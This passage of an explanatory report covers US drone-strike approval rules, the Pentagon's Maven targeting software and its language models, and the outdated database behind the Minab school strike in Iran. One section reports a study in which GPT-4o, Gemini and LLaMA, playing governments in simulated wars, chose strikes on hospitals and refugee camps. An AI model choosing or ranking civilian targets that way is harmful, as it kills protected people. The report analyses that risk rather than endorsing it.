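According to the study, Berjawi left London in 2006 for a training camp, learned to use explosives, then went home and sent money to al-Qaeda's allies in East Africa. In February 2009 Kenyan police arrested him in Nairobi, accused him of plotting to bomb Israeli targets, held him for four days and flew him back to London. He said MI5, Britain's domestic security service, questioned him there for about ten hours. British prosecutors never charged him. He returned to Somalia in October 2009, and the British government revoked his citizenship in September 2010. He wanted to appeal, but his lawyer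 feared that phoning Berjawi in Somalia could get him killed.

By then he was on a baseball card. The date of the president's approval is not public. On 23 June 2011 the task force fired at him near the port of Kismayo but did not kill him. The study attributes the failure to an aircraft malfunction, trouble with command and control, and "problems with approval authorities", which it does not explain. On 12 January 2012 a surveillance aircraft found him again while following a vehicle, but the task force did not strike. Nine days later it had another chance to strike him northwest of Mogadishu.

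| Time, 21 January 2012 | What the task force recorded |
|---|---|
| 03:59 | A white SUV enters an area under watch |
| 05:02 | An adult with "heavy strides and slight limp", identified as Peckham |
| 08:11 | Surveillance of the moving vehicle begins |
| 10:39 | A phone's SIM card and handset both match the codes on file |
| 11:03 | A missile destroys the front half of the vehicle |
| 11:31 | The same phone matches again |

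The failed strike and the fatal one were nearly seven months apart, so a single 60-day authority could not have covered both. If the limit already applied in June 2011, officials either renewed the authority at least three times or let it lapse and started again.

On the day, the task force seems to have had its two forms of intelligence: a phone, and video of a man with a limp. The phone may be weaker evidence than it appears. Al-Shabaab later executed three men for helping to kill Berjawi, and in a propaganda video one of them said that a man working with the CIA had paid him to hide a phone in the vehicle. A confession before an execution is poor evidence, and Gallagher could not establish whose phone it was. If the story is true, the match at 10:39 located only the car, and the identification of Berjawi rested on the limp and the informant. There was another match at 11:31, so by the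 usual test of whether the target's phone had gone silent, the strike appeared to have missed.

The task force almost certainly killed the man it meant to kill. Al-Shabaab announced Berjawi's death the next day and called him a senior al-Qaeda commander, and a eulogy on jihadist websites confirmed that he had trained in Somalia in 2006. It is harder to explain why a missile strike was the only outcome, when Kenyan and British officers had both had him in custody three years earlier. Gallagher suggests that the Americans may not have promptly told the British what they knew about the training camp. The Disposition Matrix, which officials began developing the year after his arrest, was supposed to close such gaps.

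### Strikes on people nobody had named

Many of the people killed in drone strikes never had a "baseball card", the profile used to vet an individual target. In a signature strike, officials approve a description of behaviour in advance, and the people running the operation decide whether what they see on the screen fits it. Nobody vets the individual or votes on him. Whitlock and colleagues reported that the White House reviewed the criteria for signature strikes as well as the lists of names, and that both the CIA and the special operations command could carry out these strikes.

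In 2012 officials said that Obama had approved strikes in Yemen on people whose identities were unknown. The officials called these "terror attack disruption strikes" and claimed that the rules were tighter than those for the CIA's signature strikes in Pakistan. The Pentagon study mentions surveillance in support of such strikes, but as The Intercept noted, it is unclear what authority governed the strikes.

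At the end of June 2012, the special operations command had the president's approval for 16 targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted at least 54 US attacks in Yemen in 2011 and 2012, which killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. Signature strikes explain only part of the difference between the number of approved targets and the number of deaths, because the CIA also had its own targets and strikes on listed men killed other people. In April 2012, a strike on a man code-named Objective Rhodes wounded him and killed two other people, whom the military recorded as enemies. A second strike killed him in July.

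The gap is similar in Pakistan. Gettinger searched press reports for men with an identifiable senior role in al-Qaeda and found 70 among an estimated 2,500 to 3,500 deaths, or roughly 2 to 3 per cent. This count misses any leader whom reporters could not identify, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for the strikes to have mostly killed people from a short list of leaders.

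### Presidential rules from 2013 to 2026

In May 2013, Obama published a summary of his rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. US forces could strike only someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and only if capture was not feasible. They also needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The civilian harm requirement was stricter than the one on the leaked slide, which was only a low collateral damage estimate.

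Trump replaced these rules in 2017 with the Principles, Standards, and Procedures, which let commanders decide on strikes within a plan for each country. Strikes still usually required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Biden's officials later found that some country plans had accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

Biden returned decisions on strikes to the president in a memorandum of October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023), operators then needed the president's permission to strike suspected militants anywhere except Iraq and Syria, and near certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

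Trump rescinded that memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his 2017 rules, which have been the framework since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The change became public gradually. In February 2025, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, while visiting Germany, had signed a directive easing the limits on commanders. Hegseth responded publicly with a one-word post, "Correct". Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) could not establish when the change had taken effect.

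Under the directive, commanders are no longer limited to targeting senior leaders of terrorist groups, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. A defence official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said high-ranking officers could strike without White House approval if the targets already had an official terrorist designation. The article linked this to Trump's order of 20 January 2025 designating drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Designation, previously one fact in a target's folder, now partly replaces the White House's review of each name.

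| Rules | Who approves | Who can be a target | Certainty that civilians will be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | White House | A continuing, imminent threat who can't be captured | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Commanders, within country plans | A wider range of group members | Near certainty, with exceptions in some country plans |
| Biden, 2022 | The president, except in Iraq and Syria | Mainly senior leaders | Near certainty |
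| Trump, since January 2025 | Senior officers | Members of designated groups, not only leaders | The 2017 standard; any current exceptions are secret |

White House spokesman Brian Hughes defended the change in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), saying the administration would not let "Biden-era bureaucracy" stop soldiers from doing their job. The leaked study partly supports that complaint, since officers had waited months for decisions on men they had been studying for years.

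The "near certainty" standard is also less reliable than it sounds, and no administration has publicly put a number on it. In January 2015 a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage, and the White House said there had been near certainty that they were not there. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* cited a strike in Somalia under the same standard that reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. It also noted that the Obama, Trump and Biden rules all let the president make exceptions, possibly without the public knowing.

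### Whether the process is a safeguard

Supporters of the process point to how slow and well documented it was. Chesney thought it critical that officials in every agency should know the legal, diplomatic and practical options before a suspect appeared. McNeal argues that a file recording each approval and each change in the intelligence lets an investigator find out later who decided what. Klein (2015) argued in *A Response to the “Drone Papers”* that the leaked slides should reassure people, because the fastest approval took 27 days and officials rejected four of 24 plans. He added that the slides were not publicity, because the people who wrote them regarded the reviews as an obstacle. Officials had decided only 14 of the 24 plans, so they rejected more than a quarter of those they decided, a higher rate than Klein's figures suggest. Klein also said that the president approved each individual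 operation, which is wrong if he meant each strike.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that the whole procedure takes place inside the executive branch and ends in a death sentence without a hearing. None of the officials who review a name hears from the person, who may not know he is on a list. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU told The Intercept that an approval lasting months implies that a person can always be targeted, whatever he is doing at the time. Common Dreams (2015) similarly pointed out that the government had never publicly defined "imminent" and was evidently stretching the word to cover 60 days.

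Secrecy also limits the documentation's usefulness. In a letter to a federal appeals court, the ACLU (2012) complained that officials were discussing the CIA's drone strikes with the Washington Post while government lawyers argued that even acknowledging the programme would endanger national security. When the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem sued over his suspected place on the list, a judge dismissed the case because it would have required the use of state secrets, according to Common Dreams (2020).

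The two sides disagree mainly about whether a strike is an act of war or a killing outside one. In a war, no army owes an enemy fighter a hearing, and the process Klein describes is far more careful than ordinary combat, but even a careful internal review is no substitute for a court if the killing happens outside a war. The slides don't resolve that disagreement, though they make it hard to claim that officials approved names casually.

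A long review can still miss an error made at the start. The source of the leak told The Intercept that analysts sometimes learned, months or years later, that a phone they had attributed to a target was his mother's. If that mistake gets into the folder, it also appears on the card, and a dozen officials may concur without anyone rechecking whose phone it is. The independent reviewers McNeal describes are meant to catch such mistakes, but no public figures show how often they do.

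When dozens of people are involved, more of them may notice something improper and report it, but McNeal also saw the danger that each could say afterwards that he had relied on the others' work. The 2025 rules reduce the number of people who share the decision. An officer who approves a strike without asking Washington will be easier to hold responsible, but fewer people will be able to warn him beforehand that he has the wrong man.

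## How the Maven software combines data and proposes targets

Officials in Washington took weeks to approve a plan against one suspect in Yemen or Somalia, whereas US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because most of the Iranian targets were military sites and commanders followed different rules for them. But the software had also changed, and by 2026 staff could read the intelligence, pick a target and choose a weapon without leaving Maven.

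### Two things called Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to scan it first. Engineers trained image-recognition models to find and label objects such as vehicles and people, and the military began using the first of them in December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

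The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, is a shared map that shows sensor feeds, intelligence reports, and the positions of targets and friendly forces, with tools for acting on them. The image-recognition models are only one of its inputs. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through the system in 2024 and has added many since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

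People call both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System "Maven", which makes the public record confusing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over Project Maven in 2023 and made it a "program of record", according to a Palantir press release cited in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The decision of March 2026 gave the Smart System the same status. Accuracy figures for Maven usually describe the image models, while speed figures usually describe the whole system and the people using it.

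### A target's path across the screen

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the system in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes what he showed. Palantir hasn't published the system's documentation, so practice in a real headquarters may differ from the demonstration in places.

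A target can start as an object in live video or a satellite image. An image-recognition model finds what looks like a missile launcher, for example, and puts a yellow box around it. An operator turns the box into a detection and moves it into a workflow with three mouse clicks. The analyst has to check that the label is right. The model can count vehicles faster than the analyst can, but its label doesn't establish whose they are or whether they are lawful targets.

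The software then lets the analyst see material on the same location from other sources, such as radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven also checks military databases and open sources, which might include social media posts, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). A person still has to judge whether an intercept and a database entry describe the same thing, and how old each one is. This check is easy to forget when the map shows a ten-year-old entry beside an image taken that morning. An out-of-date entry seems to have led to the strike on a school in Minab on the first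 day of the war.

Staff can also start from stored records instead of a live image. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the system for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders. Such a list may include places that no sensor has covered recently. Either way, someone must then nominate the target, and the software passes the nomination from one desk to the next.

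The system can rank a list of targets by strategic importance, but how it calculates this is not public. Staff with too little time will work from the top of the list, and they can't tell whether the ranking follows the commander's priorities unless they know what it is based on.

Next, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, and an officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The algorithm can also suggest the munition and the direction of attack. This step probably suits software best, because the inputs are mostly numbers and the armed forces know where their own aircraft are.

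Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target, as Defense One notes. The authorised officer can order the strike from the same screen. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the system limits the data and adapts the display to each user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets and makes it possible to work with allies, but it also means that the officer who approves a strike may not have seen everything the analyst saw.

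Afterwards, staff watch the results through the same feeds and store their damage assessments in the system. According to Klare, the software can go through those assessments and produce a new target list within minutes. A site wrongly recorded as still working could therefore soon be back on the list.

### What a language model adds

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Palantir connects such models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which is meant to allow one company's model to be swapped for another's. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documentation, describes three of the resulting tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information. Maven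 Logic lets users build small functions that run on a language model, without writing code.

Image recognition produces thousands of separate detections. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that a language model can search these for patterns over time. He said it can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. More routine uses may matter as much. Staff must work through a slow set of disclosure rules before the United States can share intelligence with an ally, and Maven has a language model to search those rules.

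Stanley put the volume at nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, roughly 1.5 billion words or up to six million pages, according to C4ISRNET (2026). The model is used because nobody could read that much, but this also makes its summaries hard to check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath in a second or two, but to check a summary properly, he would have to read the documents it was meant to replace.

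### Whether Claude suggested targets

Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir began offering it there in late 2024. Press accounts differ on what Claude did in the Iran war.

Citing two people familiar with the system, The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets during planning for the war, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Much of the later coverage relies on this report. Responsible Statecraft and The Decoder repeat the claim, and The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints part of the article. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a similar account from The Wall Street Journal, which said Central Command used Claude for "target identification" as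 well as for intelligence assessments and simulated battles.

Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, disputes that Claude directly recommends targets and says it mainly helps the other parts of Maven work together. It adds that Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise says that Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven suggests targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) falls between the two views, saying that Maven's algorithms identify potential targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities.

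These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If a planner asks an assistant running on Claude for the most important missile sites in a province, and the assistant queries a database and returns a ranked list, one witness could fairly say that Claude suggested targets and another that it retrieved them. It would be more useful to know where the ranking came from, but none of the reports includes that. Defense One's point about Maven's history shows that Maven can propose targets without Claude, but Claude may still have proposed some.

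In June 2026 Stanley told a court that US forces had used Maven to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and he called this a testament to the efficiency made possible by Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. He was supporting the government's attempt to end a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. He did not explain what Grok had done, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes, despite its headline, that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions. His claim is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language functions up to the spring. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said much the same when he complained that the military had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor.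 Anthropic's Claude probably did most of the language work in those four days. The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude, after a dispute with the company over how the military may use it.

### Accuracy, staffing and speed

Much of the early evidence about Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, its soldiers worked with the developers, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. They revised the software in 90-day cycles.

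In tests published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. The figures don't distinguish between objects that the software missed and objects that it mislabelled, although missing a launcher has different consequences from labelling a bus as one. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as weather conditions changed, and the developers then improved it.

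Probasco found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. She doesn't say how she or the corps measured performance, and practice targets on a range are easier than real ones. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If all 20 people did nothing else and each decision took only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

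Those results are old for this software, and the newer ones are about speed. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI now does in seconds what used to take hours or days. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time for threat warnings to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings are a clear gain, because a late one can kill the crew.

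None of these figures measures how often the system is wrong. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi found greater civilian harm in Somalia when early versions came into use there. The image models have very likely improved since 2024, but the public can't tell by how much or on which kinds of object.

### What "supported by Maven" can mean

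Four published totals give only rough daily averages for the strikes on Iran, because most of the totals are round minimums. The first-day figure comes from the Washington Post, and the four-day figure from Stanley's court statement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives Central Command's count for 11 March, and Klare gives the White House's count for the first 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck by the end of it | Average per day within it |
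|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (28 February) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–4 | 2,000 | about 330 |
| Days 5–12 | 5,500 | about 440 |
| Days 13–38 | 13,000 | about 290 |

The first day's total of 1,000 targets was well above the later rate of about 300 a day. Staff had most likely prepared many of those targets beforehand, since a military that plans to start a war can fill its target lists in advance. Even in the Post's account, Maven had suggested "hundreds" of targets before the war, which would not cover all of the first 1,000. The later rate is a better measure of what the system can sustain, though about 300 targets a day for weeks is still a lot for people to check.

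*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, but adds that this doesn't establish that AI independently chose every target. "Supported" could mean that an officer used Maven only to look at the map, or to pass on a request for a target that analysts had studied for years. It could also mean that an image model found the object and the software then ranked it and proposed the weapon, with an officer agreeing each time. The Marine Corps even files its routine situation reports through a Maven application, so a unit's use of Maven reveals very little by itself. Anyone reviewing a strike should ask who or what first proposed the target, and whether anyone opened the records behind it.

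A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although people who watched Stanley's demonstration had concluded that it was. The official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial".

### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. That status gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plans. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office, which Stanley heads. The ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. For the 2027 financial year the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

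By then the change was partly a formality. Every regional command already used Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Probasco, a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that there was no formal training because Maven had not been a program of record, and that the new status would prompt the services to organise it. By her account, the military was using Maven in a major war before it had a standard course on the system. She also worried that the new structure might stifle the quick changes that had made Maven popular.

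About 5,500 Marines used Maven in a single month in the summer of 2026, and a licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought its own version in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. Some NATO members had already taken part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

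The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was watching for a different change, from a system that proposes targets for people to review to one from which the military runs its operations. The official called the latter "fundamentally different". In Stanley's demonstration, the user went from detection to strike without leaving the screen, which suggests that the Pentagon wants a system for running operations.

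### Language models choosing targets in simulations

Researchers outside the military can't test the models inside Maven, but they can test ordinary versions of similar ones. In October 2025, Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*.

Each simulation had six invented countries in an air conflict, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, and another prompt summarised the results before the next turn. Fifteen of the actions were diplomacy, cyber operations and other steps short of a strike. The other 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations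 per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The percentages sound worse than the counts because a simulation counted as a violation if any of the six countries chose a civilian target even once. Together, the countries could take up to 252 actions per simulation. If they took all of them, LLaMA chose a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of its actions and Gemini in about 0.4 per cent. Those rates are still far too high for attacks on hospitals or refugee camps. The difference between LLaMA and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4o and Gemini may be equally likely to choose civilian targets.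 The setting made little difference.

The models also chose strikes with higher expected death tolls in later turns. Drinkall estimated the deaths from striking each dual-use and civilian target by averaging the tolls of three real attacks on similar places. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are crude, and he advises using them only for comparison, but the rise appeared with all three models.

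The study supports Drinkall's practical conclusion that the choice of model affects the risk of unlawful targeting, so a military that replaces Claude with another model ought to test the replacement on targeting tasks first. The study does not show how often Maven proposes unlawful targets. The models it tested acted as governments, with nobody to overrule them, and chose from a preset menu that included a refugee camp. Half the options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison, and its models were ordinary commercial versions that newer ones have since overtaken.

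The test also left out uncertain information. Every hospital on the menu was labeled "hospital", so a model that struck one did so despite the label. A model inside Maven would not have that label if the database entry were out of date.

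## How databases of sites go out of date, and the strike on the Minab school

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the US military's records of foreign sites. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces relied on one of those records when they attacked a building in the southern town of Minab. They believed it was part of a naval base, but it had been a primary school for about ten years.

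### How a building gets into the database

DIA analysts create a record in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) for a site if they think the military may someday need to know about it. The record has an identifying number, coordinates and a five-digit code for the site's function. Each digit of the code narrows the category, so a planner can find every naval base on a coast without reading the individual records. The planner sees the analyst's conclusion about a site's function but not the photograph it was based on.

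Analysts normally assume that a building inside a base's fence serves the base. That is sensible, but the assumption may no longer hold if the fence is later moved and the building is left outside it.

Planners can use the date of the last review to judge how far to trust a code, but the date can mislead them. A reviewer who finds every field filled in and no new reports attached may pass a record as current without looking at a recent picture of the site.

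The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The DIA plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

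Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA records against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A naval site in Iran might have waited a long time for attention because, according to the same report, the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had not made Iran's navy a priority.

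The no-strike list is separate and protects only the places entered on it. If the DIA has coded a school as part of a base, a planner who searches the list for that building will probably find nothing, and may take the empty result as confirmation of the coding. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). The center was updating the list until the staff cuts of 2025.

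### How quickly a list decays

Very few buildings change their use in any one year, but target lists are long and some records are old. Suppose a fraction p of sites change use each year, and nobody has checked a record for t years. The share of records that are now wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

The table applies this to a list of 1,000 targets. The yearly rates are only illustrative.

| Sites that change use each year | Wrong entries if last checked 2 years ago | 10 years ago | 20 years ago |
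|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 49 | 95 |

If a target list is 99 per cent accurate and US forces strike 1,000 targets from it in a day, as they did on 28 February, they hit about ten places that are not what they think. Most of the wrong entries would be empty barracks or disused depots, where the mistake wastes a missile, but a few would be places full of people.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

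On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Just Security gives the usual short explanation, that the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave Congress a more complicated account that July.

The CIA meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The CIA had the building's street address but not its coordinates, so an officer estimated the position from the numbering on nearby streets. Soldiers use this kind of method to find their way on foot, but it is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The officer chose the wrong building, a few hundred metres from the right one.

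China had moved its embassy in Belgrade in 1996, but American databases still had it at the old address, so the list of protected sites failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers then compared the target's coordinates with a database entry based on the CIA's own nomination, so the two matched. One intelligence officer doubted the location and phoned colleagues before the strike, but he failed to stop it.

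Tenet told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the workforce was stretched. China's government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

In Belgrade the attackers had the wrong location for a real target, while in Minab they had the right coordinates for a building whose purpose had changed. In both cases, the protected site was missing from the records where planners would have looked for it, and someone inside the system had noticed a problem but did not reach the people preparing the strike.

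### The school leaves the base, 2013 to 2018

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off from the base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the strike's causes, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. According to Bloomberg, the dividing walls and separate entrances seem to have been in place by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

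The school was one of more than 30 of that name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had fathers at the base next door, and others came from Minab's mostly Baluch population. An analyst who came across the name might have noticed the connection with the Guard, but that connection did not make the school a military site.

The DIA should have caught the error during routine upkeep of its own records. Clear commercial images were available, so the site was probably a low priority for the agency and nobody changed the code. Changing it would probably have been enough to get the building off the target list. Military experts told Semafor that staff would have removed it once they knew it was a school.

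### An analyst's note, 2019

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who later prepared the strike. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, and that agencies had not shared this information sufficiently.

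The difficult work was already done, and the analyst, or whoever maintained the DIA's official record, only had to copy the finding into it. It isn't public whether the analyst had the authority to change the record or knew that the tool wasn't connected to it.

Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery they used was seven years old. It would therefore date from about 2019, after the school had painted its playground, so even this old imagery may have shown that the building was a school. If so, the reviewers either didn't look closely or saw the naval base they expected to see. According to Semafor, people with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared newer images with older ones.

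### The warnings about old intelligence

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior military officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list needed fresh vetting. According to Common Dreams, three sources said that commanders bypassed these warnings shortly before the strike for reasons of "expediency". The sources also said that the bypass directly contributed to the attack on the school (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Harici, a Turkish news site, adds that both the MIDB and its unfinished replacement showed that the information needed updating before use.

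The claim that commanders overrode warnings is the most damaging one about them, because it means the safeguard worked. The reported warnings were about the age of the intelligence on targets in Iran, which is less specific than some headlines suggest. No public account describes a warning that the Minab building was a school.

A warning about a large part of a target list is hard to act on a few days before a war. Staff would have had to recheck every old entry, drop those they couldn't recheck, or ask for a delay. But US forces could have left doubtful fixed sites off the first day's list and struck them later with little disadvantage, since the sites would still have been there in a week.

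### How the compound became a first-day target

The Minab compound was a deliberate target, and Semafor's sources thought it had probably come from a list that Central Command had built over decades. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) released a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that refers to "preselected lists" and to the school's place among "verified targets".

The error seems to have occurred in target development, the second phase of the joint targeting cycle, when staff must confirm what a site is now. Just Security writes that Central Command officers reportedly created coordinates from the DIA's coding without checking it against current imagery or other intelligence. Bloomberg reports that staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for day one.

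Several other checks stood between the list and the missile:

- Staff can ask for target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence is accurate. The step is optional, and it is not known whether Central Command requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.
- In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers would normally look over each target again. If something seemed odd, they could ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab.
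- The military lawyer works from the same file. Just Security points out that a legal review based on old DIA data would not have revealed the mistake.
- The collateral damage estimate would have been low if staff believed that the building was an unoccupied military facility. The children were inside the target itself, where the estimators had no reason to expect any.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have questioned the entry, but Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's few remaining specialists reviewed the site before the launch.

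The lawyer, the estimators and the planners all relied on the DIA's code, so only someone who checked the building in a current image or on an ordinary online map could have caught the error. Staff either skipped or may have skipped these checks. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day also left less time for further confirmation.

### The missiles

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 on the morning of Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. When the news reached the school in Minab, staff started phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Just Security puts the attack on the school between about 10:00 and 10:45, when 170 to 264 pupils were present. One father collected his son, drove to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

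Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Just Security | A Tomahawk hit the school, and three missiles hit the compound in quick succession |
| Torpey | Two Tomahawks hit the school |
| Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least one US missile hit the school, the exact number unverified; munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound |

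The counts differ partly because "the compound" can mean the school's grounds or the whole naval site, so a missile that landed on the base may appear in one count but not in another.

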